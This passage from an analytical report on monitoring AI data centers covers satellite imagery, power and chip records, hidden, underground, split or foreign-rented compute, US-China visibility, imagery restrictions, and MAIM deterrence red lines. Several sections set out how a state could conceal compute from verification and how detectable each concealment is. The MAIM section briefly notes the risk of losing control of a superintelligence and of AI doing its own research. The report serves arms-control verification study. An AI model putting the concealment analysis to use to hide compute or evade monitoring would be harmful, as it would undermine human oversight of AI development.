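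The calculation also assumes that the chips can work together, but Epoch AI's definition of a single data center doesn't require a network between its buildings. Horinger's operating buildings are in two separate zones, and if the link between them is slow, the largest practical training run may be one that fits in the South zone. A satellite image taken while crews are digging cable trenches might show a connection between the zones, but it wouldn't show the speed of the cables.

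An estimate of a site's computing capacity is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what any one user could do there. It is a good estimate of actual use only when an observer has separate evidence that one company has the whole site to itself, as xAI did at Colossus 2 when it was training its own models there.

### DeepSeek-R1 and computing capacity as a proxy

States watch data centers partly because they expect the country with more computing capacity to have better AI. DeepSeek tested that expectation in January 2025 when it released R1, which it had developed with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required. The company gave much of the credit to better algorithms.

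AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses DeepSeek's R1 model to argue that chips and data centers are unreliable proxies for progress. It quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers in the Biden and Trump administrations "professed to have been surprised". The Cipher Brief took this as a sign that American intelligence agencies had done some initial research but hadn't given a warning.

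That evidence is suggestive but weak. Officials may have received a warning and missed or ignored it, and outsiders can't check what the agencies had written. AI Frontiers says only that R1 "possibly" shocked the intelligence community.

Whatever the agencies knew, better satellite images would not have prevented the surprise over DeepSeek. An accurate count would have shown that the company had far fewer chips than its American rivals, and an analyst who judged it by computing capacity would have been more confident that it was behind. Small clusters are also hard to detect from their energy use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power requirement of 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, and Epoch AI's searches tend to miss sites below 100 MW.

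AI Frontiers proposes that observers also follow algorithms, new model designs and more efficient uses of data. It says these could matter as much as chips, and over a short period they can. If one company's methods get the same result from a fifth of the computing, an observer who looks only at its chips will underestimate it fivefold, a larger error than any in the Horinger table. Satellites can't detect such improvements, but observers can learn about them from published papers and openly released models, and Chinese companies have released many of both. If a company kept a better method secret, its rivals would have to find out from its results or through spying.

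Later evidence suggests that efficiency changes how much computing a company needs but does not remove the need. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that a chip shortage probably drove many of the advances that Chinese developers published. Once a method is public, competitors with more chips can use it too, so it does little to reduce their advantage in the long run. Computing capacity is therefore a better guide to what a country can do over several years than to which company will release the best model next month.

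TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (September 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was building a data center for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. At half an H100 each, the chips would provide about 80,000 H100e, nearly as much as Huawei's running buildings at Horinger. If they use as much power per chip as Epoch AI expects in Building 6, they would need around 280 MW of IT power, so the site should be visible from orbit.

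Its opening date is harder to predict from images, because an observer could see a finished building with all its cooling equipment and still not know whether the chips had arrived. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and DeepSeek's order would take half of them. People close to DeepSeek may be the better source. In the summer of 2026, a transcript circulated online in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in private for about four hours. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, he spoke in detail about the company's computing infrastructure, how it trains and deploys its models, and Huawei's systems.

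## Searching for hidden and dispersed data centers

Most of the sites described so far belong to companies that announce them. A state that wanted to keep an AI program secret could put the chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building, split them among many small sites, or rent them in another country. Each choice weakens some of the signs that searchers rely on, but none removes them all, because the chips still use power, give off heat and break down, and someone still has to supply them.

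### India's nuclear tests in 1998

In 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's Rajasthan desert. American diplomats confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and India did not test. In May 1998 India announced five nuclear explosions at the same site. American intelligence agencies had given no warning. By then Indian engineers had a fair idea of what the satellites could see. They did the revealing work when the satellites were least likely to see it and kept the site looking normal the rest of the time.

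Besides the problem with the images, a review for the CIA led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah criticized the assumption that India's new government would hold back, although its leading party had said before the election that it favored nuclear weapons.

A large data center would be harder to disguise in this way, because a training run that lasts 100 days gives off heat during every satellite pass, while a crew preparing a test can stop work until the satellite is gone. The risk of showing evidence to a rival applies more directly to data centers. When the United States confronted India in 1995, it helped India learn what to hide.

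*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that early nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. The stronger safeguards that followed have had no known major failures, though undetected violations wouldn't appear in that record.

### Which signs remain

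| Location of the chips | Signs that weaken | Signs that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Underground or hardened site | Large buildings, rooftop cooling equipment | Excavated rock, vents or warm water, power lines or fuel deliveries, staff |
| Ordinary industrial building | New construction, a new power line | Cooling too large for the stated business, steady electricity use, too little output for the power used |
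| Many small linked sites | Large halls and substations, concentrated heat | Repeated orders from the same suppliers, staff at every site, data links |
| Rented capacity abroad | Nearly all physical signs in the renter's own country | Contracts, payments, data traffic, the landlord's staff and records |

Missing chips can point to any of the first three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a classified government program has probably bought its chips through traceable channels, so sales records offer some protection against secret projects.

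In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to use such records to estimate the most capacity that could be hidden. They used Epoch AI data that link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

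The bound is weaker than it looks. A hidden cluster could also contain some of the 15.7 million chips, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. A state with its own chip factories could also leave some of their production unreported.

### What the feasibility grades mean

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart grade the feasibility of several search methods. They expect a state could set up each of the following in less than a year.

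| Method | Grade | Reason | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual satellites | High | Can show construction of data centers, chip factories and power infrastructure | Unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and may confuse them with other industrial buildings |
| Infrared satellites | High | A working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day | None listed |
| Geophysical detection of underground construction | High | Intelligence agencies already use such methods | May not distinguish a data center from another underground project |
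| Power grid analysis | Medium | Large sites need a lot of power | A state may be able to generate substantial power covertly |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means some innovation is necessary, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. Scher and Thiergart assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of the grades.

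The grades describe how easily a state could set up a search method, not how likely it would be to find a particular site. Visual satellites are graded High, but Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips. They suggest that searching may be effective if the sites of concern hold more than 50,000 chips.

The infrared grade also looks too high, because a satellite that passes every day or two would need many images to show that a building's temperature stays steady around the clock.

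### Underground and underwater sites

Putting a data center underground hides the building, but the operator still has to remove the heat. Huawei's running buildings at Horinger use about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power per H100e, so 100,000 H100e would need about 210 MW at that rate. A year of that heat would warm a cube of rock more than 500 meters on a side by about 20 degrees Celsius. Heat would spread only a few meters through rock in that time, so the operator has to carry it out in air or water. The outlets may be some distance from the entrance, which makes them harder to identify as part of the site, but they are just as warm.

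The amount of excavation depends heavily on the chips. With Huawei's CloudMatrix system, 100,000 H100e would fill about 5,500 racks. At three square meters per rack, including aisles, and a five-meter ceiling, the hall would occupy about 80,000 cubic meters. Nvidia's standard racks would need about a tenth of that, before adding space for power and cooling equipment. A hall that small could fit into an existing mine or bunker, so searchers might see no new excavation.

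Geophysical methods measure effects such as vibrations or small changes in gravity. They are most useful when a searcher already suspects a location, and many need instruments on or near the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, and only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical methods.

Power lines are harder to disguise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that a state could bury them, but that the work would take a long time and be visible from space. An on-site generator or small reactor would remove the need for a power line, but its waste heat would add to the heat the state has to hide.

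Underwater sites are easiest to detect while crews are building or repairing them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of about 2 MW each. By comparison, the module Microsoft ran on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 drew 0.24 MW. Only about 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the necessary power cables, and searchers can track these ships by radar and by the identification signals that commercial ships transmit.

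Once the pods are running, their transformers hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second. A listening buoy would have to be within about 5 to 20 km of them to pick this up, probably inside the other state's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

Maintenance is a bigger obstacle for the operator. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Technicians can walk to a failed cable in a mine, but not on the seabed. The paper therefore rates underwater sites as less likely than underground or disguised ones, which seems right as long as large training runs need so much hands-on repair.

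### Ordinary industrial buildings

A factory already has a power connection, truck traffic and a reason to give off heat, so anyone searching for a data center hidden inside one has to find something that doesn't fit the factory's stated purpose.

Cooling equipment is a good clue to larger hidden data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100e can fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters but give off about 10 MW of heat, which usually requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. An operator with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100e fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

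A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer suggests a similar limit. His image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed four with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. The sample was small, and recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than finding one in a country. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if the owner is hiding them.

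False alarms make a national search harder. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, of which 20 contain hidden clusters. A method that flags 90 percent of the hidden clusters and 1 percent of the other buildings would produce 18 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Analysts would need other evidence to tell them apart.

Electricity records can help find hidden data centers, because data centers draw power steadily, day and night. But so do bitcoin mines, cold-storage warehouses and many factories. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW.

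Comparing a factory's power use with its output is more informative. An aluminum smelter uses about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity per metric ton. If it diverted 210 MW to computers all year, it would make about 130,000 tons less aluminum than its electricity use implied. An analyst could look for that shortfall in shipments of ore and metal. The test works much less well if the factory's products vary or outsiders can't measure its electricity use.

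### Twenty small sites instead of one

A country could also split the 100,000 H100e among twenty sites of 5,000 each. At Horinger's ratio, each site would need 10.5 MW of IT power. With hardware as efficient as that at Colossus 2, it would need only 4.2 MW, well below the 10 MW at which Clymer's classifier was reliable. A country with less efficient chips is therefore easier to search.

Suppose each site has a 10 percent chance of discovery in a year, and the outcomes are independent. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measured rate. The chance that searchers miss all twenty is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times:

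- Chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent

Splitting a 210 MW cluster into 20 small sites gives searchers more opportunities to find part of it. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. At 1 percent per site, that chance falls to 18 percent. If searchers would have a 90 percent chance of finding the cluster at a single site, splitting it reduces the risk of any discovery only if the chance of finding each small site is below about 11 percent.

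Finding one site may be enough to show that a state broke a promise, but it would reveal little about how much computing capacity remains hidden. If searchers have a 10 percent chance of finding each site in a year, they would find two of the twenty on average, leaving 90,000 H100e undiscovered. Their chance of finding ten or more would be less than one in 100,000.

In practice, the chances of finding each site wouldn't be independent. If all twenty use the same disguise, a search method that fails at one will probably fail at the rest. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the disguise hides every site completely and a 50 percent chance that it leaves each site with a 20 percent chance of discovery. The average is still 10 percent per site, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 88 to 49 percent.

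Shared suppliers, staff and data links have the opposite effect, because one lead can expose many sites. If there is also a 30 percent chance each year that someone reveals the full list, the chance of finding at least one site rises from 88 to 91 percent, and the chance of finding all twenty rises from almost zero to 30 percent. A searcher who has found one site should therefore trace its equipment orders and contractors before returning to a general search.

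Baker and colleagues write that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Twenty sites need more technicians and guards than one, but most of these workers may not know what the chips are for or that other sites exist.

### Training across distant sites

Small sites can carry out a large training run together only if the links between them are fast enough, because in ordinary training all the chips exchange results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years.

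Dedicated fiber changes that. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* modeled a run on 23 sites with a combined 10 GW, connected by 4,800 km of cable:

1. Completing the run in 100 days allows about 4.8 seconds for each batch of training data.
2. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, the sites have to exchange their results within about 250 milliseconds.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the cable.
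4. At 6 million gigabits per second, the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.

The network linking the sites would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. However, each site would use 300 to 800 MW, so this is not a plan for hiding them. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get enough power, because long links add engineering work and points of failure.

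Other methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, for example, which Google researchers developed, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before a central program combines the changes. Exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100.

The latest version, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also removes the need to wait. Sites send pieces of the model while they continue training, and the central program goes ahead without any sites that are slow or broken. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, chips run as a single group spent 40 percent of their time on useful work, and splitting them into 16 groups raised this to 86 percent. The models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones.

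That result shows an advantage in coping with failures, but it doesn't measure how much efficiency training loses when sites are far apart. The real experiments used only thousands of chips. Google has also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across separate locations at about the speed of a single site. This is more direct evidence, though leading models are far larger. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers still lack clear measurements of how the efficiency loss grows with model size and distance.

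Scher and Thiergart consider a hypothetical penalty of 30 percent and judge that a state could easily absorb it. But it would make the network somewhat easier to find, because the operator would need 26 sites instead of 20 to finish in the same time. If each site had a 10 percent chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 88 to 94 percent.

Companies already link distant sites openly. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centers, and in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager calls them a network of sites supporting one job. Epoch AI's IT power estimates for the first Wisconsin building and the Georgia campus total 1,005 MW, nearly as much as New Carlisle. An analyst who ranks campuses only individually would miss this combined capacity.

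A training method in which data centers communicate rarely may be able to use existing buried cables, which leaves no new trenches to see. Searchers would then need network traffic data, which satellites can't provide.

### Capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity may be in a large, well-known data center, where the searcher lacks only the customer's name. A tenant with 100,000 H100e would occupy about 7 percent of a site the size of Colossus 2.

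A count of data centers inside a rival's borders can therefore underestimate the computing capacity its companies can use. The count can also be too high if foreign customers rent capacity there, and better images would not correct either error.

Contracts, payments and large data transfers are more useful. A state has a good chance of learning about them if the landlord is in its own territory or an ally's. Elsewhere, it may depend on informants or intercepted messages. A customer may also rent through a subsidiary or reseller. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would require computing providers to identify their customers, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

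### Data centers in orbit

Several companies want to put AI chips in space, where sunlight is plentiful and data centers don't need a grid connection. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, and Google announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers.

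Searchers would look for data centers in orbit by watching satellite factories, launches and ground stations, since there would be no cleared land, substations or cooling towers to find. Launches are very hard to hide, and governments and amateurs already track objects in orbit with radar and telescopes.

Solar panels would also limit how much computing a satellite could do. Sunlight near Earth carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, and a panel might turn a quarter of that into electricity. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing, 100,000 H100e would need about 84 MW, which would require a quarter of a square kilometer of panels. The chips would also need large radiators, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. Measuring the panels would give an observer a firmer upper limit on power than cooling equipment gives on the ground.

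The satellites' purpose would be harder to determine. A communications satellite also has large panels, and its owner could add AI chips without changing its appearance much. Inspectors could count the chips before launch but would have little chance of doing so afterward.

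## What the United States and China can see of each other

Satellites can photograph data centers in Texas as easily as in Inner Mongolia. The United States and China differ much more in the written information they make public, which is the source of most leads, addresses and chip counts.

### Paper trails in the two countries

| Source | What it adds to an image | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
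| US air quality permits | Number and capacity of generators | Some sites have far fewer generators than their load requires |
| US utility and grid plans | Power promised to a site, and when | A customer may use much less than planned |
| US lawsuits | Equipment the owner hasn't announced | Groups suing xAI alleged 33 turbines; the regulator later confirmed 46 |
| US company statements | Chip types, users, power | Elon Musk announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2 months too early |
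| Chinese local government notices | Completion dates | Officials have reasons to exaggerate a project |
| Chinese tenders | Notice of a project, sometimes before construction | A tender may never lead to a busy data center |
| Chinese local media | Number of projects and workers in an area | Planned and operating capacity are easy to confuse |
| Chinese company documents | Type of server | They may not give the number installed |

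*全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a Chinese article on the country's 500 AI computing centers, reports 458 tenders related to such centers in 2024 alone. Even Dong'e, a county in Shandong province, planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. According to the article, local governments are judged by the money invested, the number of racks and the computing capacity built. Their notices are therefore better evidence that a project exists than that anyone is using it.

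CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) reports that American companies often face local opposition to their data centers and Chinese companies don't. This opposition can help foreign observers monitor American sites. Anyone in Beijing could read what xAI's opponents in Memphis found out about its turbines, but a site that nobody opposes has no such record.

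The companies also differ in what they disclose. Musk boasted about Colossus 2, while DeepSeek has never acknowledged the roughly one-gigawatt site it is reportedly planning in Ulanqab. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that all the reporting relies on unnamed sources. The 160,000 chips in TechNode's report would need only about 280 MW, so they may be a first phase, or one of the reports may be wrong.

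Visits can fill some of the gaps. In September 2026 a team from SemiAnalysis toured Galaxy, a campus in Ulanqab planned for up to 800 MW of IT power. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) reports that the builders delivered the first 120 MW within a year and that the whole campus is for two internet companies. The cooling design has no central chillers, which could badly mislead an analyst who estimates power by counting them. The team also found that Chinese builders rarely go fully modular because labor is plentiful, which qualifies SemiAnalysis's earlier description of modular construction as standard in China. They cite a local report of 22 data center projects and nearly 30,000 construction workers in the surrounding zone.

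### How much capacity China has

Everlyn and colleagues found in September 2026 that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They counted over 1,000 facilities in China with more than 24 GW in total, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. They attribute the disagreement partly to missing company records, but differences in what people count could produce a spread this wide even with perfect records.

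| What is counted | Capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Power needed by the AI chips in China | About 4 |
| All data centers in SemiAnalysis's count | 24 |
| The same, plus projects with a delivery date | 44 |
| The same, plus other announced projects | 74 |

The first row is a rough calculation that multiplies ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e inside China by 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, the ratio at Huawei's Horinger campus. The true figure may be higher, because China has about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which do little computing for the power they use. Even at 6 GW, AI chips would need only a quarter of SemiAnalysis's total, and the rest is ordinary servers and empty space.

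The same problem arises within a single city, Ulanqab, which had about 1.2 GW online in 2025. 赛格大道 puts the city's combined operating and planned capacity at 12.5 GW in June 2026. Treating that total as working data centers would overstate operating capacity roughly tenfold.

Vacancy figures are also confusing because "vacancy" can refer to empty racks or to idle chips. A Chinese government research institute calculated that in 2025 the country's AI computing centers could supply 3.8 billion chip-hours and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 37 percent. A research institute of the server maker Inspur puts usage at about 30 percent. Yet Alibaba's chief executive says that hardly a chip in its cloud servers is idle. The low averages and his claim can both be true if the big companies' halls are full and many local governments' halls are not. An analyst who applied the 30 percent average to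 a fully used Alibaba campus would underestimate its activity by a factor of about three.

Leasing makes it hard to assign capacity to companies. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity, or roughly 5 GW, and rents nearly all of it. A count of company-owned buildings would therefore show almost no capacity for ByteDance, and adding tenants' figures to landlords' would count the same data halls twice. American stock filings help only a little, because the two Chinese landlords listed in the United States, GDS and VNET, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 to 2026.

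ChinaTalk avoided buildings altogether and counted chips:

| Origin of the chips | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

The largest item is outside China, so even a perfect satellite survey of the country would miss more than a third of the computing capacity that Chinese companies can use. It is also one of the least certain items, and the estimate for smuggling is no more certain. ChinaTalk raised its median smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of a single alleged plot worth $2.6 billion.

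A second ChinaTalk article independently estimated the total from the computing that China's AI models need and got nearly the same figure. With errors this large in both estimates, some of that agreement is probably luck. ChinaTalk is confident only that the total is within an order of magnitude of the truth.

The Chinese government publishes totals too, in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second). One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to an official speech that gave 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. Converting this to H100e requires knowing the number format. If those are 8-bit operations, they equal 0.8 million H100e. If they are 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed, they equal 1.6 million, fairly close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million inside China. The official total for June 2026, 2.45 million petaflops, would be 1.2 million H100e in the 8-bit case or 2.5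 million in the 16-bit case.

China looks closer to the United States when the two are compared by gigawatts than by chips. SemiAnalysis's figure of 24 GW for China is 43 percent of the American total, but by ChinaTalk's count, China has access to only about a seventh of the world's AI computing capacity. An American observer who looked only at cleared land and substations would overestimate China's position.

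### What Chinese companies can see of American sites

On June 1, 2026, Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a company based in Changchun, posted detailed satellite images of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters in California on social media. The United States had recently sanctioned the company for allegedly helping Iran. A company spokesman called the release "routine satellite news" and said that images from its Jilin-1 satellites were publicly available (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*). The company also posts pictures of iron mines, volcanoes and World Cup stadiums, so it is hard to tell whether it chose Nvidia to make a point.

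The pictures show that a Chinese company can photograph a chosen American building in detail, and a data center in Indiana is no harder to photograph than an office in Santa Clara. No Chinese company appears to have published an image of an American AI data center. This is only weak evidence that none has taken one, because a company working for a government customer would have no reason to publish its images.

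Chinese analysts also need fewer images of their own, because Americans publish so much. Epoch AI's free database describes most of the largest American sites building by building. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) includes a single picture of 40 campuses with more than 24 GW due in 2027, most of which already have outdoor cooling and electrical equipment in place. These sources would be good material for training software to recognize data centers. An American training similar software for Chinese sites would have far fewer confirmed examples.

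Chang Guang has already trained such software for military targets, using 16 Nvidia A800 chips, according to *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026). Those chips equal about 5 H100e, so computing capacity is no obstacle to automated searches.

Chinese satellites are also returning images sooner. In July 2026, two satellites from the private company MinoSpace sent back images 1.5 hours after reaching orbit, and the company says its satellites can now identify targets on board before sending data down. *AI-powered Chinese private satellites set 1.5-hour orbital imaging record* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, presents this mainly as a help in floods and landslides. For finding data centers, onboard recognition could matter more than speed, because a satellite that sends down only relevant images can search a larger area.

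### What is public about official monitoring

The National Reconnaissance Office runs America's intelligence satellites, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyzes their images. Both agencies keep secret which Chinese data centers they watch, how often they watch them, and how accurate their estimates are. China's intelligence services keep the same information about American sites secret. The public estimates of Chinese capacity come from private researchers, who can't compare their results with the classified ones.

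ChinaTalk's article shows how little outsiders know about China's computing capacity. ChinaTalk could only hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate. When ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing serves Chinese companies, none would answer. A government could require them to, which would narrow ChinaTalk's estimated range more than another year of satellite images would.

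The Washington Examiner reported that President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton oversees the agencies that would do this kind of monitoring, but his appointment is not evidence that the task force is counting Chinese data centers.

The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). The request concerns who can get commercial images, not what the agencies should look for.

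### Who can get the images

The committee's request followed a year in which the US government showed how much influence it has over commercial suppliers. During the war with Iran, Planet Labs first delayed its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On April 4, 2026, it told customers that it would withhold the images indefinitely at the government's request. Shakil (2026) reported that the government had asked every satellite imaging company to do the same. The change applied retroactively from March 9, according to The Wire (2026). Vantor had imposed limits earlier, but said it was following its own policies. The US government is these companies' largest customer, so it may not need to order them to withhold images.

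After an American request, the European Union also agreed in July to delay its free Copernicus images of the Gulf, including those from Sentinel-2, by 24 hours, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026). Planet began restoring access that month, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but in late November Militarnyi still described the restoration as partial.

A gap of several months matters for tracking construction, though a one-day delay hardly does. The 118 days from March 9 to SatNews's report on July 5 are longer than the warning that recognizable equipment gave at Colossus 2, Abilene or Madison. A similar restriction at the wrong time could have hidden that equipment for the whole warning period from anyone relying on American commercial images. Buyers might get the withheld images later and reconstruct what happened, but they would have had no advance warning.

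The restrictions also covered places far from any American base, including Gaza and southern Lebanon. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes Planet's April decision as covering the entire Middle East, which would include Khazna's data center at Ajman. A researcher checking the company's progress that spring would have had to use Sentinel-2's coarser images.

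Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that such restrictions work against adversaries. When American companies stopped selling, he said, Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places. *長光衛星、170以上の国・地域にリモートセンシング情報サービスを提供* (人民網, People's Daily Online, Japanese edition, 2026) reports that Chang Guang alone serves more than 170 countries and regions. A government can usually switch suppliers, but journalists and academics may find that harder because of cost, sanctions or doubts about the source.

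Some Gulf states have responded by acquiring their own satellites. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) argues that this mostly replaces one dependence with another. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with 25-centimeter resolution and decides for itself where to point them, but it built them with a Finnish company that is subject to EU export controls. Saudi Arabia has signed a defense pact with Turkey and Pakistan, whose satellites rely on foreign parts or Chinese rockets.

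These satellites would also be only partly useful for watching data centers. Turkey's best optical satellite has a resolution of 0.7 meters, which is slightly too coarse to identify a site's main features. The Emirati satellites produce only radar images, which are harder to read than optical ones.

A smaller state or a researcher would do well to buy images of American sites from Chinese companies and of Chinese sites from American ones, since neither has much reason to protect the other country's secrets. The buyer still has to consider whether someone has altered the images. The Washington Post faced this problem in May, when it used 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media to document damage at American bases. Kelevitch writes that the newspaper checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2. The same check would confirm that a data hall exists and roughly when its roof went on, but at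 Sentinel-2's resolution of 10 meters per pixel, it could easily miss that someone had edited out some of the chillers.

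## Acting on the evidence: deterrence and mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that has found a rival's data center and estimated its size must still decide how to respond. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to watch each other's AI projects and threaten to sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance. Many of the paper's critics doubt that states can observe enough of each other's projects for this to work.

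### The case for MAIM

Superintelligence, in the paper, means AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the argument for critics. It has six premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons so fast that its rivals could no longer defend themselves, perhaps not even with nuclear weapons. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
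2. Rivals can't trust a promise that it would use the AI peacefully.
3. The most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming.
4. Rivals can see such a project, because it needs huge data centers that give off a lot of heat, and because security at most AI companies is lax.
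5. Rivals can also disrupt it.
6. They would rather do that than let another state dominate them.

If all six are true, a state considering a bid for dominance should expect to lose its project before finishing it, and so has a reason not to start.

The fourth premise holds well for the largest sites, since nobody has a good way to hide a gigawatt of heat. It is weaker for smaller sites, which an operator could put in an existing mine or bunker.

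MAIM would also require states to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, not just find data centers, so that they don't sabotage a site that merely runs AI services for consumers. States would use the threat of sabotage to press for transparency, including inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone. According to AI Frontiers, the paper also recommends building data centers in rural areas, where an attack would put fewer civilians at risk.

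Satellites rarely help distinguish a dangerous project from a consumer service, because one hall can train a model and serve customers in the same week. They can easily show whether a data center is far from a city, and a remote site is easier to monitor because its exhaust doesn't mix with a city's. But companies choose sites mainly for power and speed of construction, and xAI put both of its Colossus data centers in Memphis.

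### Which red lines an outsider can check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, tested the proposal against standard deterrence theory. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for a threat to work:

- The rival can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
- The threatening state can monitor the red line.
- It can communicate the red line clearly.
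- It is believably able to carry out the threat.
- It is believably willing to.
- The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
- The rival responds to costs and benefits.

AI red lines that are impossible to bypass tend to be impossible to monitor from outside. The table compares five candidate red lines using the detection methods and error rates from earlier sections.

| Red line | What satellites and energy data show | How late | How surely |
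|---|---|---|---|
| A campus above a set IT power | Cooling equipment, substations, turbines | Usually before it opens, by six weeks to five months once the equipment is recognizable, or over a year with an early lead | Usually within a factor of 1.4, but worse with unfamiliar cooling, and hidden or split sites may escape |
| Full operation | Turning fans, vapor, warm cooling units | Days or weeks after the start, depending on cloud and satellite orders | Good evidence that a site is running, poor evidence that it is at full load |
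| A large training run | Nothing distinctive from orbit; a fast meter on the power supply may show the rhythm | Minutes to a day with a meter | At least 96 percent in simulations if the operator hides nothing, much less with batteries |
| Automated AI research | A busy data center, as before | No date to observe | Not at all |
| A dangerous capability | Nothing | Only after a disclosure, a leak or an attack | Not at all |

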